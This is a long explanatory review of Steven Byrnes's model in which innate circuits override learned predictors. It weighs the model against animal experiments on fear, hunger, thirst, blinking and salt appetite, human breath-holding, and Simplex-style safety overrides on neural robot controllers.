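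From these two effects, Byrnes concludes that training pushes the predictor to output the value of the next override, however far in the future that is, or the average value if overrides vary. Because the overrides depend on the output, the output settles where it equals the average of the overrides it leads to. In his example, production runs from 0 to 10. At an output of 2, which is usually too much, 90% of overrides force production to 0 and 10% force it to 10. Their average is 1, so the output drifts down. At 1.7, the split is 83% to 17%, so the average equals the output and the drift stops.

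One reader objected that such an output does not really predict the next override. An hour after a meal, production is correctly low, but the next override will almost certainly be "on", because "off" comes only after too much production. Byrnes replied that even a low output is sometimes too much, and that his claim concerns the state in which the loop finally settles. He accepted that "prediction" suggests a passive forecast of an outside event, which this isn't. Under the learning rule, a resting output that only ever led to "on" overrides would creep upwards until some "off" overrides occurred, so the circuit stays calibrated only if it makes mistakes in both directions.

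### Fear at the top of a ladder

Byrnes finds a possible real case in *Feeling Great*, a book by the psychiatrist David Burns. As a schoolboy, Burns wanted to join the stage crew for a play but was afraid of heights. His drama teacher put a 12-foot ladder in the middle of the stage and told him to stand at the top until the fear went away. Burns was terrified for about 15 minutes, then the fear suddenly disappeared, and afterwards he loved climbing ladders.

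On Byrnes's reading, the context hardly changed while Burns stood on the ladder, so his fear predictors kept giving the same high output. Since that output was also their training signal, they learned nothing. Eventually an innate circuit responded to the long, taxing alarm, during which nothing had happened, by forcing his heart rate and stress hormones back to normal. This override gave the predictors a large error to learn from. In the numbers above, the output stayed at 1.0 for a quarter of an hour, then fell to 0.17 over five updates and remained there.

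If this is right, staying on the ladder after the fear has gone should matter. Byrnes told a reader that he would be much less confident of a lasting cure if Burns had been taken off the ladder a fraction of a second after calming down. A single update would have left the output at 0.7. Someone who climbed down after five minutes, still frightened, should learn very little, because the calm output on the ground would serve as the training signal for the last moment on the ladder for only about 0.3 seconds. Ten seconds of calm at the top would give the predictors more than 30 times as long to learn.

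The story is one man's recollection, and it has other possible explanations, such as Burns noticing that the ladder was steady. An animal experiment also conflicts with the simplest version of Byrnes's reading. *Layered control architectures in natural and artificial systems* (Prescott and Redgrave, 1996) describes work by the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux in which animals learned to fear a tone that came with an electric shock. After the shocks stopped, the fear faded over several weeks. The researchers then damaged part of the frontal cortex, and the fear returned at full strength on the next trial.

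Prescott and Redgrave infer that the amygdala had kept the link between tone and danger, and that the frontal cortex had learned to suppress it. If Burns's fear worked the same way, the old value of 1.0 was still stored somewhere, and a new signal of about −0.83 was counteracting it. Byrnes's circuit could allow for this if signals from the frontal cortex are part of the predictor's context, since the predictor could learn to give them a negative weight. In that case, the override would not have erased the fear, which could return if the suppressing signal failed.

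### Errors that go uncorrected

While the innate circuit defers to the predictor, the only check on the predictor's output is another output of the same predictor. Outside information enters only through overrides, which depend on what the innate circuits can sense. An error they can't sense may therefore last indefinitely.

Suppose a worker's stress predictor outputs 0.17 in every situation at the office, although nothing there is dangerous, and the innate circuit forces a reset only when the output stays above 0.2. Moving from a desk to a meeting does not correct the output, because it is 0.17 in both places and the error between them is zero. Byrnes describes an extreme version in which the override is defined as the predictor's current output. The predictor would then keep its random initial output forever, because every override would match it.

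Such errors can also produce evidence that seems to confirm them. Byrnes compares the default mode to a self-fulfilling prophecy, as when someone about to undergo a painful procedure expects to become tense and becomes tense as a result. If a circuit measured only heart rate, its measurement would match the prediction.

In engineering terms, these are missed alarms. A processor checks every one of its branch predictor's guesses, but in Byrnes's model most outputs are never independently checked. The Neural Simplex design of Phan and colleagues also retrains its network while the fallback is in control, but the machine's safety there doesn't depend on what the network learns.

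False alarms also do lasting damage, because the predictor learns from them. If the timer forces production off after 30 minutes and lunch regularly comes after 40, each premature stop trains the predictor to make fewer enzymes before lunch. The "on" override at lunch trains it to make more, and the output settles somewhere in between.

Even the overrides may not be fully independent of learning. Byrnes gives the example of someone alone in bed who laughs at a funny thought. In his theory, laughter is an innate reaction to a certain mixture of arousal and calm, and thoughts can produce that mixture through other predictors. An error in one predictor could then become part of another's training signal.

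### Evidence and objections

Byrnes calls the circuit a toy model. As of his last revision of the account, in June 2026, he had worked through the algorithm only in his head and had not simulated it. According to *New version of Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, which lists the year's changes, he added a new introduction to the model because many readers had struggled to follow it.

He also doubts that the brain has a strict two-way switch, and thinks a weighted average is more likely. Suppose the override counts for 80% of the signal and the predictor for 20%. Each update then moves the predictor's output 24% of the way to the override's value instead of 30%, and five updates take it from 1.0 to 0.25 instead of 0.17. The predictor learns more slowly but still approaches the same value.

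Byrnes places most of the predictors in the striatum and amygdala, and thinks dopamine neurons carry their training signals. Adam Marblestone, writing in Asterisk, finds support for the theory in neuroscience but calls it "far from validated in its details". He cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes expects the genome to have built many specialised circuits. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each signalling to a different compartment of a learning centre in the brain. This is good evidence that one brain can contain many separate training signals, but it doesn't show that a predictor ever receives its own output as one of them, which is the central claim about the loop.

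A reader with some knowledge of control engineering argued that the loop could oscillate. If the predictor looks 0.3 seconds ahead and its output repeats every 0.3 seconds, the output always matches its value 0.3 seconds later. The error is then zero, so learning never removes the oscillation. The reader wondered whether this might explain epileptic seizures.

Byrnes agreed that the error would be zero, but argued that the predictor would not start to oscillate, because a constant context produces a constant output unless the connections change, and they change slowly. The reader answered that a neuron can fire rhythmically on a constant input, and that slow learning is hard to reconcile with a man who loses his fear in one session. Byrnes replied that the speed of learning is separate from the speed of reacting, so a golfer who needed a thousand blows to learn to flinch could still flinch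 instantly afterwards. He added that a startle reaction, once it begins, keeps the circuit in override mode until the reaction ends, like the latches that engineers use against chatter. He also noted that epileptic seizures have many causes and can begin in areas that he doesn't think contain these loops.

Neither Byrnes nor the reader ran a simulation. Byrnes's argument makes it less likely that learning would create an oscillation, but the reader's point about the error still holds. If a rhythm with the right period arose for some other reason, deference would not correct it.

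Another objection was that some behaviour seems too complex for the brainstem and appears too early to be learned. Newborn Virginia opossums climb into their mother's pouch and attach to a teat after a gestation of 11 to 13 days. The reader suggested that learned circuits might start life with some useful settings. Byrnes replied that climbing towards a smell and turning at random at obstacles might be enough. He cited a 1982 study in which infant rats without a cortex appeared to suckle normally, though he acknowledged that the cortex is only part of his Learning Subsystem. Even if the reader was right, he said, the brain would still need a learning algorithm and innate signals to train it. That seems correct for the loop, because inborn settings would change the predictor's first outputs but not how overrides adjust them.

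The wider disagreement is about whether the cortex learns from scratch. According to Byrnes, evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker would reject this claim, while connectionist neuroscientists such as Randall O'Reilly would probably accept most of his view.

### The brain as layers of control

The idea that the brain has fixed and flexible parts is much older than Byrnes's model. In 1884, the neurologist John Hughlings Jackson described the nervous system as a series of centres, from the most automatic at the bottom to the most modifiable at the top. He argued that damage to a higher centre leaves the one below it in control. In *Layered control architectures in robots and vertebrates*, Prescott, Redgrave and Gurney (1999) compared the layers of the vertebrate brain with those of Rodney Brooks's robots.

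Their main example is how a rat defends itself, which Prescott and Redgrave had described three years earlier. The spinal cord and hindbrain pull a paw away from something hot and close the eye against a puff of air. The midbrain responds to threats that have not yet touched the rat, making it freeze when the threat is far away, flee at a middle distance and attack at close range. The amygdala lets a learned cue, such as a light that used to come before a shock, set off the same reactions, and the frontal cortex can suppress them.

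The lower layers can work without the higher ones, much like a fallback in an engineered system. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare summarise experiments in which researchers cut through rats' brains at different levels. Rats left with only the hindbrain could still make component movements. Those that also kept the midbrain could perform individual actions, and those that kept the region above it, which contains the hypothalamus, could produce whole motivated sequences. *Time, control, and the nervous system* (Haimerl, Rodrigues and Paton, 2025) notes that animals whose brainstem is cut off from the brain above it can still walk, chew and swallow, but their movements are stereotyped and adapt poorly to new circumstances.

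In the rat, as in Brooks's robots, a higher layer can suppress or replace the output of a lower one, whereas in Byrnes's model the innate circuit overrides the learned predictor. Prescott and Redgrave mention the dental patient who manages not to assault the dentist. The accounts differ partly because they concern different outputs. The patient can keep his hands still, but Byrnes's loops control reactions such as heart rate, which he can't slow at will. LeDoux's experiment doesn't fit this distinction as easily, because there the cortex suppressed an involuntary fear. In Byrnes's model it could do so only while the innate circuit was deferring to the predictor. Once an override began, a signal from the cortex would have no effect on the result, or only a small one if the switch is a weighted average.

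Higher centres can also act through a reflex without overriding it. Stretching a muscle triggers a reflex in the spinal cord that makes the muscle contract. Haimerl and colleagues describe how the brain can adjust the sensors inside the muscle so that they respond as if it had been stretched. The reflex then moves the limb while still correcting for unexpected pushes.

Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The basal ganglia*, proposed that vertebrates also have a central switch. When two systems compete for the same muscles, such as one for feeding and one for escape, the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, select which one gets control. Byrnes puts many of his predictors in the striatum, the main input to the basal ganglia, and leaves the decision to override them to innate circuits elsewhere. A brain could contain both a switch that selects between actions and one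 that accepts or overrides predictions. Prescott still regards the brain as a layered control system, and in *Brain-inspired Cognitive Architectures for Robotics* (2025) he counts how it coordinates perception and action among the hardest open problems.

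## Experiments on animals and people

Byrnes's model predicts that a learned signal will control a bodily response before any outside evidence arrives, and that an innate circuit will replace that signal if the evidence contradicts it. The first half is well established for digestion, which is Byrnes's own example. *A food-sensitive olfactory circuit drives anticipatory satiety* recounts Ivan Pavlov's finding that food cues increase an animal's salivary, gastric and pancreatic secretions before it eats. Recordings of the neurons that control hunger and thirst show more clearly what happens when no food follows.

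### Hunger neurons

AgRP neurons are a small group of cells in the hypothalamus that become more active as an animal goes without food. Switching them on makes a well-fed mouse eat voraciously, and silencing them makes a mouse stop eating. Most researchers used to think these cells responded to hormones and nutrients in the blood, so they expected the cells' activity to fall slowly as the body absorbed a meal.

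Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, found a much faster response. They gave the cells a protein that glows more brightly when a cell is active, and measured the glow through an optical fibre in awake mice. When ten mice that had fasted overnight received a pellet of chow, the glow fell by 37% within five minutes, and 96% of that fall came before the first bite. The cells responded little to a rubber stopper of similar size, or to chow when the mice were not hungry.

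When the researchers took the chow away after two minutes, the activity came back, but much more slowly than it had fallen. The time constant (the time needed for about 63% of a change) was 15 seconds for the fall and 258 seconds for the recovery. Peanut butter hidden under the cage, where the mice could smell it but not see or reach it, lowered the glow by 12% after a minute, but the effect was gone within eight minutes.

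Beutler, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamics of Gut-Brain Communication Underlying Hunger*, investigated what makes the fall last. When mice could see and smell chocolate in a small cage but not eat it, the glow was 20% lower at five minutes but only 7% lower at twenty. When they could eat the chocolate, the glow was 29% lower at five minutes and 25% lower at twenty, and it stayed low after the researchers removed the chocolate.

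They then pumped liquids straight into the stomach. A liquid food had lowered the glow by 20% when the infusion ended. Water and sucralose, a sweetener without calories, each lowered it by about 2%. The cells responded to the food on each mouse's first infusion, so this response does not have to be learned.

It is harder to tell whether the early response to the sight and smell of food is learned. Chen and colleagues saw it on each mouse's first trial, but laboratory mice grow up on chow and could have learned the response before the experiment. The response also appeared on the first trial with chocolate, which was new to the mice. Either some of the response is innate or the mice recognised chocolate as food because it resembled other food. Learning played some part, because the response's time constant shortened from 40 seconds on the first trial to 17 on the fourth.

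*Nutritive, Post-ingestive Signals Are the Primary Regulators of AgRP Neuron Activity* (Su, Alhadeff and Betley, 2017) tested learning more directly, using two strawberry-flavoured gels, one with calories and one without. According to Neuroscience News' *Shutting Off Hunger's Alarm System*, AgRP neuron activity in hungry mice did not drop at the sight or smell of a gel they had never eaten, but it did after they had eaten the gel with calories once. When the researchers then gave these mice the calorie-free gel, the activity fell in anticipation, stayed low for about 200 seconds and then rose again.

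Of the hunger experiments, this one comes closest to showing a learned signal that the brain trusts by default and then overrules. What ended the drop is less certain. Betley's explanation is that the animal needs 200 seconds to detect that no nutrients have reached its gut. But mice that had never tasted the gel with calories also had a drop of about 200 seconds after they ate the calorie-free gel. The effect of eating may wear off after that time unless nutrients renew it, in which case no circuit has to detect an error. A watchdog timer works in a similar way, restarting a computer unless a program keeps resetting the timer. Byrnes's circuit also has a timer, so it could fit either explanation.

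The learning half of his model fits the results better. When mice ate the calorie-free gel repeatedly, the brief drop in AgRP activity became smaller. The return of activity may be a training signal, because *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015) reports that mice avoid having their AgRP neurons switched on. Chen and colleagues suggest that this could teach mice to eat the food they find, since hunger returns if they don't.

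The gut's response needs no learning, but it can change with what an animal eats, so it may be less fixed than an engineered fallback. *Incretin receptor agonism rapidly inhibits AgRP neurons to suppress food intake*, a 2025 study of mice, found that blocking the receptor for GIP, a gut hormone, weakened the effect of glucose on AgRP neurons. The same group had found that a high-sugar diet also weakens this effect, without changing the effect of other nutrients.

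Treating AgRP neurons as a gauge of hunger is also a problem, because they drive eating yet are quiet during the meal. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* and the later *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* propose that the neurons release a chemical signal that outlasts their activity. Siemian (2021) trained mice to report whether they had fasted or were full. Switching AgRP neurons on made full mice report that they had fasted, but silencing the neurons in fasted mice did not reduce the hunger they reported. The gel experiment therefore shows a reversal in one group of cells, but the mouse may have been hungry throughout.

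The optical method is also limited because it measures the combined glow of many cells. A 37% fall in brightness therefore does not mean that firing fell by 37%, and a few cells could be doing the opposite of the rest. Electrical recordings support the general result. In *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking*, an AgRP neuron's firing fell sharply once a hungry mouse began to feed.

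### Thirst neurons

Drinking quenches thirst tens of minutes before the water has changed the blood. Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking*, recorded drinking-promoting neurons in the subfornical organ, a small forebrain structure that monitors the blood. In five thirsty mice, their activity began to fall at the first lick and was much lower within a minute. Blood samples showed no change after five minutes. The mice stopped drinking just as the activity returned to its normal level.

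When the mice drank very salty water, the activity at first fell as it did with pure water, but after about a minute it rose again. The fast signal therefore depends on how much the mouse drinks, and a slower one on how salty the drink is. Unlike AgRP neurons, these cells did not respond to the sight of water or to a cue paired with it. Licking an empty bottle had no effect, but a piece of cold metal in the mouth lowered the activity.

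Zimmerman, Huey and colleagues (2019) traced the slower signal to the gut in *A gut-to-brain signal of fluid osmolarity controls thirst satiation*. Water infused into the stomach lowered the activity after about 105 seconds. Salt solution raised it, and stronger solutions raised it more. Both effects came before any measurable change in the blood. Cutting the vagus nerve below the diaphragm made them much weaker, so this nerve, which connects the gut to the brain, carries at least part of the signal.

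In one experiment, the researchers infused salt into the stomachs of dehydrated mice and then let them drink pure water. The activity fell while the mice drank, then rebounded whenever they stopped. The same dose of salt injected elsewhere in the body did not cause this rebound, so the signal that reversed the drop must have come from the gut.

The cells also affect behaviour, a point on which the evidence from the hunger studies was weak. Zimmerman and colleagues found in 2016 that silencing the cells stopped dehydrated mice from drinking, and in 2019 that water infused into the stomach removed the mice's thirst unless the researchers used light to switch the cells back on. Each experiment used only four or five mice, although the effects were large.

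This left open whether the signal from the mouth was learned or a reflex present from birth. In *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation*, Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026) tested this with sham drinking, in which an animal drinks but its body never absorbs the water. The thirst neurons quickly became less active and stayed that way for tens of minutes, in proportion to the amount the animal drank. With repeated sham drinking the effect faded, as a learned response does when the expected result stops coming. Experiments with salty water showed that learning could also change the response in the other direction.

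*The Neural Basis of Pre-gastric Satiation*, a doctoral thesis from the University of California, San Francisco, describes the same fading in thirst neurons of the rat median preoptic nucleus. It also reports that the early feeling of fullness during feeding depended on detecting calories in the mouth, and that sweetness alone was not enough.

Thirst is now the best example of a learned signal controlling a response by default until a bodily signal overrules it. But the evidence comes from two species and two groups of neurons, and nobody has yet shown every step in one animal.

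Zachary Knight, whose laboratory did much of this work, told Scientific American that "the logic is very similar in both systems", hunger and thirst, with a fast estimate from the mouth or throat and a slower confirmation from the gut. The sham-drinking result suggests one difference, because hunger neurons recovered about 200 seconds after a calorie-free meal, but thirst neurons stayed quiet for tens of minutes although no water had been absorbed. Salt in the gut reversed the thirst response in about a minute. A missing confirmation therefore has little effect on thirst at first, while evidence against the prediction acts quickly, which is closer to what Byrnes means by deferring to the predictor.

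### Reflexes that work without the predictor

A fallback is of little use if it fails whenever the predictor does. The best-studied test of this in animals is blinking. In the usual experiment, a rabbit hears a tone, and a quarter of a second later a puff of air hits its eye. The puff causes a reflex blink from the first trial. After a few hundred trials, the rabbit also blinks at the tone, so the eye is closed when the puff arrives.

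In the early 1980s, David McCormick and Richard Thompson showed that damage to the interpositus nucleus, a small region deep in the cerebellum, abolished rabbits' learned blink on the same side. The rabbits still blinked at the air puff. They could also learn to blink with the other eye, so the damage had not stopped them from hearing the tone or paying attention to it.

John Welsh and John Harvey objected in 1989 that cerebellar lesions might impair blinking in general. Using weaker stimuli, they found that the reflex was also slower and smaller after the lesions. Joseph Steinmetz, Thompson and others replied in 1992 by testing animals with a puff too weak to cause a strong reflex. The lesions still removed the learned blink but left the weak reflex, which a general impairment of blinking would not easily explain.

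A lesion is permanent, so it cannot separate storing a memory from using it. In 1993, David Krupa and colleagues used a drug to switch off parts of the circuit temporarily while they trained rabbits. When the drug acted on the interpositus nucleus, the rabbits learned nothing and later had to start from the beginning. When it acted on the red nucleus, a relay between the cerebellum and the muscles, the rabbits did not blink at the tone during training but did so as soon as the drug wore off, so they must have learned while the drug was active.

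These experiments establish that the reflex works without the learned blink, but they don't show that it overrides the learned blink. If the puff comes without a tone, the reflex still closes the eye, which makes up for the missing prediction. If the tone comes without a puff, the rabbit blinks unnecessarily, and the reflex does not stop it. The learned blink fades only over later trials. When the tone and puff both come, the two blinks add together.

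The circuit does have one feature that resembles Byrnes's default mode. The inferior olive, a brainstem structure, carries the training signal from the puff to the cerebellum. Once a rabbit has learned to blink, the cerebellum inhibits the olive, so a predicted puff produces little further learning. But this training signal depends on the puff and on how well the rabbit predicted it, whereas in Byrnes's loop the predictor's own output replaces the training signal.

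In 1978, Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren cut through rats' brains above the midbrain, which disconnected the whole forebrain, and kept the rats alive by tube feeding. When they ran solutions into the rats' mouths, the rats licked and swallowed sugar water, and gaped and shook their heads at bitter quinine, much as intact rats do. Jacob Steiner, a researcher in oral biology, had earlier found that the faces of human infants born without most of the forebrain also responded differently to sweet and bitter tastes.

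The operated rats also accepted less sugar after a meal than when they were hungry, so even the hindbrain's response depends on the state of the body. But they would not look for food and would have starved with food beside them. An intact rat that becomes ill after a sweet drink learns to reject that drink the next time, but rats without a working forebrain kept swallowing it.

That last result shows an override in the opposite direction from the one in Byrnes's model. An intact rat innately swallows sugar, but a learned signal reverses this response. As in the layered systems of Prescott and Redgrave, the lower circuit can control the response by itself, but here the higher one overrides it when the two conflict.

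### A cue that changed its meaning overnight

In 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge published an experiment on rats in which a change in the body immediately reversed a learned reaction. Whenever one lever slid out of the wall, a tube delivered a salt solution about three times as strong as seawater into the rat's mouth. When a second lever appeared, the rat received sugar water. The rats learned to approach the sugar lever and avoid the salt lever, sometimes retreating to the far side of the cage.

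The researchers then injected the rats with drugs that made them short of sodium, which they had never been before. The next day the researchers presented the salt lever again but delivered no salt. The rats went straight to the lever, and sniffed and nibbled it as they did the sugar lever. They had not tasted salt since the injection, so they could not have learned that it was now pleasant.

The need for salt is innate. *Parallels and Overlap*, a review of how bodily needs affect the brain's dopamine system, describes animals that eagerly drink strong salt solutions as soon as they lack sodium, even if they have never tasted one. This response needs the forebrain. In a 1986 study by Grill and colleagues, rats whose forebrains had been disconnected did not accept more salt when they lacked sodium.

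The rats' learned avoidance disappeared on the first presentation, before any retraining, because salt had become worth having. Although this looks like an innate signal overruling a learned one, the rats were still using what they had learned when they ran to the lever, since no innate circuit could link a particular metal lever to salt.

Byrnes's wider theory can explain this if the learned circuits make several separate predictions, including one of the taste of salt, and innate circuits set that taste's value according to the body's current need. The brain then still uses the prediction, and only its effect on behaviour changes. In the car, by contrast, the monitor discards the network's command.

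Other theories of learning explain the result about as well. The rat might store a map of what leads to what and use it to work out the consequences of approaching the lever. This would explain the result if the rat also had an innate way of valuing salt when it needs it. The experiment does count against the simplest kind of predictor, which stores a single number for how good or bad each cue has been, because the salt lever's number would still have been negative on the morning of the test.

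### Holding one's breath

People can hold their breath, but not for long. The brainstem generates the rhythm of breathing, and as carbon dioxide builds up, the urge to breathe grows until nearly everyone gives in. The diaphragm begins to contract involuntarily well before then. The innate drive to breathe overrides voluntary control, not a learned prediction, so breath-holding is not evidence for Byrnes's loop. It is still a clear example of an override triggered by a proxy, in this case carbon dioxide.

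The danger in holding one's breath is running out of oxygen, but the urge to breathe depends mainly on carbon dioxide. Sensors in the brainstem respond to acidity, which rises with carbon dioxide. Other sensors in the arteries of the neck respond to oxygen, but only weakly until it is low. This normally works because the body produces carbon dioxide at about the rate it uses oxygen.

Hyperventilation, breathing faster or deeper than the body needs, breaks the link between oxygen and carbon dioxide levels. The blood leaving the lungs already carries about 97% of the oxygen it can hold, so extra breaths add little, but a minute of hard breathing can halve the carbon dioxide level. The swimmer then starts with nearly the usual amount of oxygen but with carbon dioxide far below the level that produces a strong urge to breathe.

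Albert Craig measured the effect in 1961. The table gives his average results. It includes the pressure of each gas in the lungs when the person gave up, in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). Before a normal breath-hold, carbon dioxide is at about 40 mmHg and oxygen at about 100.

| Condition | Time held | Carbon dioxide | Oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| At rest | 87 s | 51 | 73 |
| At rest, after hyperventilation | 146 s | 46 | 58 |
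| Exercising | 62 s | 54 | 54 |
| Exercising, after hyperventilation | 85 s | 49 | 43 |

After hyperventilating, people at rest could hold their breath for almost a minute longer, and they had less oxygen left when they gave up. Exercise lowers the oxygen further because the muscles use it faster. People tend to lose consciousness when their oxygen pressure falls to around 30 mmHg, so an average of 43 mmHg on giving up leaves little safety margin, especially for a swimmer determined to finish a length.

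Diving adds another hazard. At a depth of 10 m, the surrounding pressure is twice that at the surface, which doubles the pressure of the oxygen in the lungs. A diver with an oxygen pressure of 50 mmHg at that depth may feel well. During the ascent, the oxygen pressure falls to about 25 mmHg, even without counting the oxygen used on the way up, and the diver can black out just below the surface.

The fallback also fails underwater. Someone who faints from holding their breath automatically starts breathing again, which lets them recover on land but draws water into their lungs underwater. Similarly, stopping is a safe fallback for a car but not for a legged robot in mid-stride.

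The second column of figures shows that the trigger is not a simple threshold for carbon dioxide either. In 1954, Ward Fowler asked people to hold their breath as long as they could, then take a few breaths of a gas with about 8% oxygen and 7.5% carbon dioxide. The breaths did not improve their blood gases, but they relieved the discomfort, and the volunteers could hold their breath again while their oxygen continued to fall. Movement of the chest and lungs therefore also affects the urge to breathe, which gives the override a second input that can be a misleading guide to oxygen levels.

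### Telling a switch from a sum

Most of these results would look much the same whether the brain switches between two signals or adds them. Suppose the activity of a thirsty mouse's neurons is 10 units above normal, the signal from the mouth lowers this to 2, and salt in the gut then brings it back to 10. A switch might have disconnected the mouth's signal, or the gut's signal might have added 8 units.

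Changing the learned signal while keeping the gut signal the same could separate the two explanations. Cold water would be a convenient way to do this, because Zimmerman and colleagues found that it lowers the activity more per lick than warm water does. If the cold drink lowers the level to 1, a switch would still return it to 10 once the salt took effect, whereas addition would raise it only to 9. The experimenters would have to match the amount each mouse drank and check that the neurons' activity was not already at its minimum.

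The limited evidence leans towards a graded combination. The change in thirst neurons' activity rose linearly with the saltiness of the infusion, with no jump at a threshold. In 2019, Zimmerman and colleagues also imaged single neurons in the median preoptic nucleus and found that the same cells responded to signals from the mouth, the gut and the blood. For hunger, Beutler and colleagues found that infusing food into the stomach halved the later response to chow, from a 32% fall in the glow to a 16% fall. Simply adding the signals together would not produce this reduction unless the cells were already close to their lowest activity.

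Byrnes already doubts that the switch is strict, so a weighted average would be compatible with his view, but it makes his model harder to distinguish from others. For example, the brain might instead keep a single running estimate of what the body will need and update it with evidence from the eyes, mouth and gut. The gut would have more influence because it is usually more reliable, but no circuit could override the others. This account explains the halved response to chow, since a mouse with food in its stomach can expect to eat less. In the same experiments, mice with a larger drop on seeing the chow did eat more over the next 20 minutes, although the drop accounted for only about a third of the variation.

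The fading of learned responses does not settle the matter either, because standard theories and Byrnes's both predict that sham drinking and calorie-free gel will lose their effect. In standard theories, animals learn from the difference between what they expected and what happened, whichever signal was in control at the time. Byrnes differs in claiming that the predictor trains on its own output between overrides. To test this, researchers would have to record the training signal itself during those periods. The recordings above don't do this, because they are of neurons that combine the predictions with signals from the body.

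Lesion experiments can show that a reflex survives without the learned response, which is good evidence that the two don't share a vital part. But they can't show which would prevail in an intact animal, because the lesion removes one of them. That takes an experiment in which both are working and conflict, and the results of such experiments differ. Salt in the gut overrode the learned signal from the mouth, but a learned aversion overrode the innate liking for sugar.

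## Experiments on learned controllers in simulation and on robots

Engineers can arrange a conflict between a predictor and an override much more easily than biologists can. They can reverse a robot's steering, count how often the robot breaks its safety rule, and repeat the test with the override switched off. They can also compare a network trained with an override running to one trained without it.

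### Retraining after each takeover

Phan and colleagues first posted Neural Simplex in 2019 and tested it in simulation. While the fallback is in control, the network keeps producing commands, but the machine does not carry them out. A program simulates each command one step ahead, penalises the network heavily if the machine would have left the recoverable set, and updates the network. The program never uses the fallback's commands as training examples, because the network might then imitate the fallback and perform worse.

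In one study, a rover moving at up to 0.8 m/s had to reach a target among 12 fixed obstacles. The fallback braked, turned to a randomly chosen safe heading and moved off. It returned control once the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 m away, which ruled out another takeover for four steps. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs and controlled the rover for 70,974 steps, each of which produced one update. The researchers relied on the Simplex proof for safety and measured how the updates affected the network. The table gives the network's results without any override, from the same 1,000 starting points each time.

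| Updates | Unrecoverable command | Ran out of time | Reached target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

These 71,000 updates helped more than three million additional steps of ordinary training. The updates concentrated on situations where the network performs badly, because that is where takeovers happen. The network still needed the override, since it gave an unrecoverable command in 8 of the 1,000 runs.

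The other study simulated an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Nothing can remove insulin once the pump has delivered it, so the fallback could only switch off the pump. Phan and colleagues deliberately gave the network too little training. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. Tested without the fallback, the network gave an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 runs before retraining and in none afterwards. But the simulated patient was a set of linear equations, and a real patient's response is harder to predict.

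### Reversed steering

If the model is exact, a Simplex monitor needs to predict only one control period ahead. Jäger and colleagues tested this in 2026 with a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. They made the normal controller steer the wrong way to see how the monitor responded.

The first tests simulated the robot with the same equations used to calculate the recoverable sets. In 4,000 runs with a lookahead of one period, or 0.05 s, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m from the path. Later tests used a more realistic simulator, with wheel slip and sensor noise, and finally the robot itself. The table gives the largest distance from the path in the tests on circular paths.

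| Lookahead | Realistic simulator | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

A lookahead that was sufficient in the equations let the real robot stray more than 11 m, although the columns are not exactly comparable because the real robot also drove tighter circles and sometimes had two fallbacks to choose from. The longer lookahead allows for wheel slip, delays and anything else the equations omit. The researchers chose its length by trial, so the proof does not establish that it is long enough.

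With a lookahead of 0.5 s, the robot broke the 1 m rule in 3 of 129 overrides, all three in tests with two fallbacks. With 0.75 s, it had no violations in 70 overrides, which is compatible with a true violation rate of up to 4.2% at 95% confidence.

The researchers also trained a neural network to copy recorded human driving and let it control the robot. In three runs on an urban test track, it needed about one override per run, none longer than 1.05 s, and the robot stayed within 0.41 m of the path. Because the network rarely needed correcting, these runs are better evidence that the override seldom interferes than that it prevents accidents.

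### How long the decision takes

Deciding whether to switch takes little time. The slowest of 81,749 decisions on the delivery robot took less than a tenth of the control period. The network can be a bigger problem for timing. Nesti and colleagues divided one chip into two isolated virtual computers, one running a network under Linux and the other running the monitor, the fallback and the motor control. They first tested this setup on a pendulum that a motor had to keep upright, with a new command every 4 milliseconds.

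Across 10,000 measurements, calculating how close the pendulum was to falling took at most 0.4 microseconds, and the switching logic took at most 3.1 microseconds. Getting a command from the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, nearly the whole control period at worst. The monitor therefore also switches to the fallback when the network's command is late.

To save computing time, Nesti and colleagues left out the one-step prediction that the safety proof requires. Their monitor checks only whether the pendulum is recoverable now, not whether it will still be recoverable after the next command. They report that this never caused a failure in their tests, probably because their estimate of the recoverable set was cautious.

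Their second machine was a rover that drove along a corridor using a lidar and a camera. Its monitor used only the lidar. As the rover came closer to an obstacle, the override limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stopped it until a person released it. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the override sent a stop command within 100 milliseconds.

In another test, they simulated an attacker who doubled the network's speed commands to 2 m/s. The rover weaved, but the override slowed it near the walls and it reached the end without a collision. The test was hard because the researchers had kept the safety distances at the sides small. They did this to avoid false alarms in the 2 m wide corridor, and partly because the network could normally command no more than 1 m/s. But they mostly describe single runs, so their results give no failure rate.

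### Stopping without leaving the path

An override that keeps a robot safe can still make it fail at its task by moving it to a position its network wasn't trained on. This is a particular problem for *diffusion policies*, networks that learn from human demonstrations to turn random noise into a short sequence of movements. If a barrier-function filter pushes a robot arm sideways to avoid a person's hand, the arm may end up in a position that no demonstration included.

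*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) instead limits the override to slowing or stopping the arm along the path the network has chosen. The network receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so a slowed arm looks to the network much like one moving normally. Up to 1,000 times a second, the monitor calculates every position the person and the arm could reach before the arm can stop. It allows the next movement only if they cannot touch, or if any contact would be too gentle to hurt.

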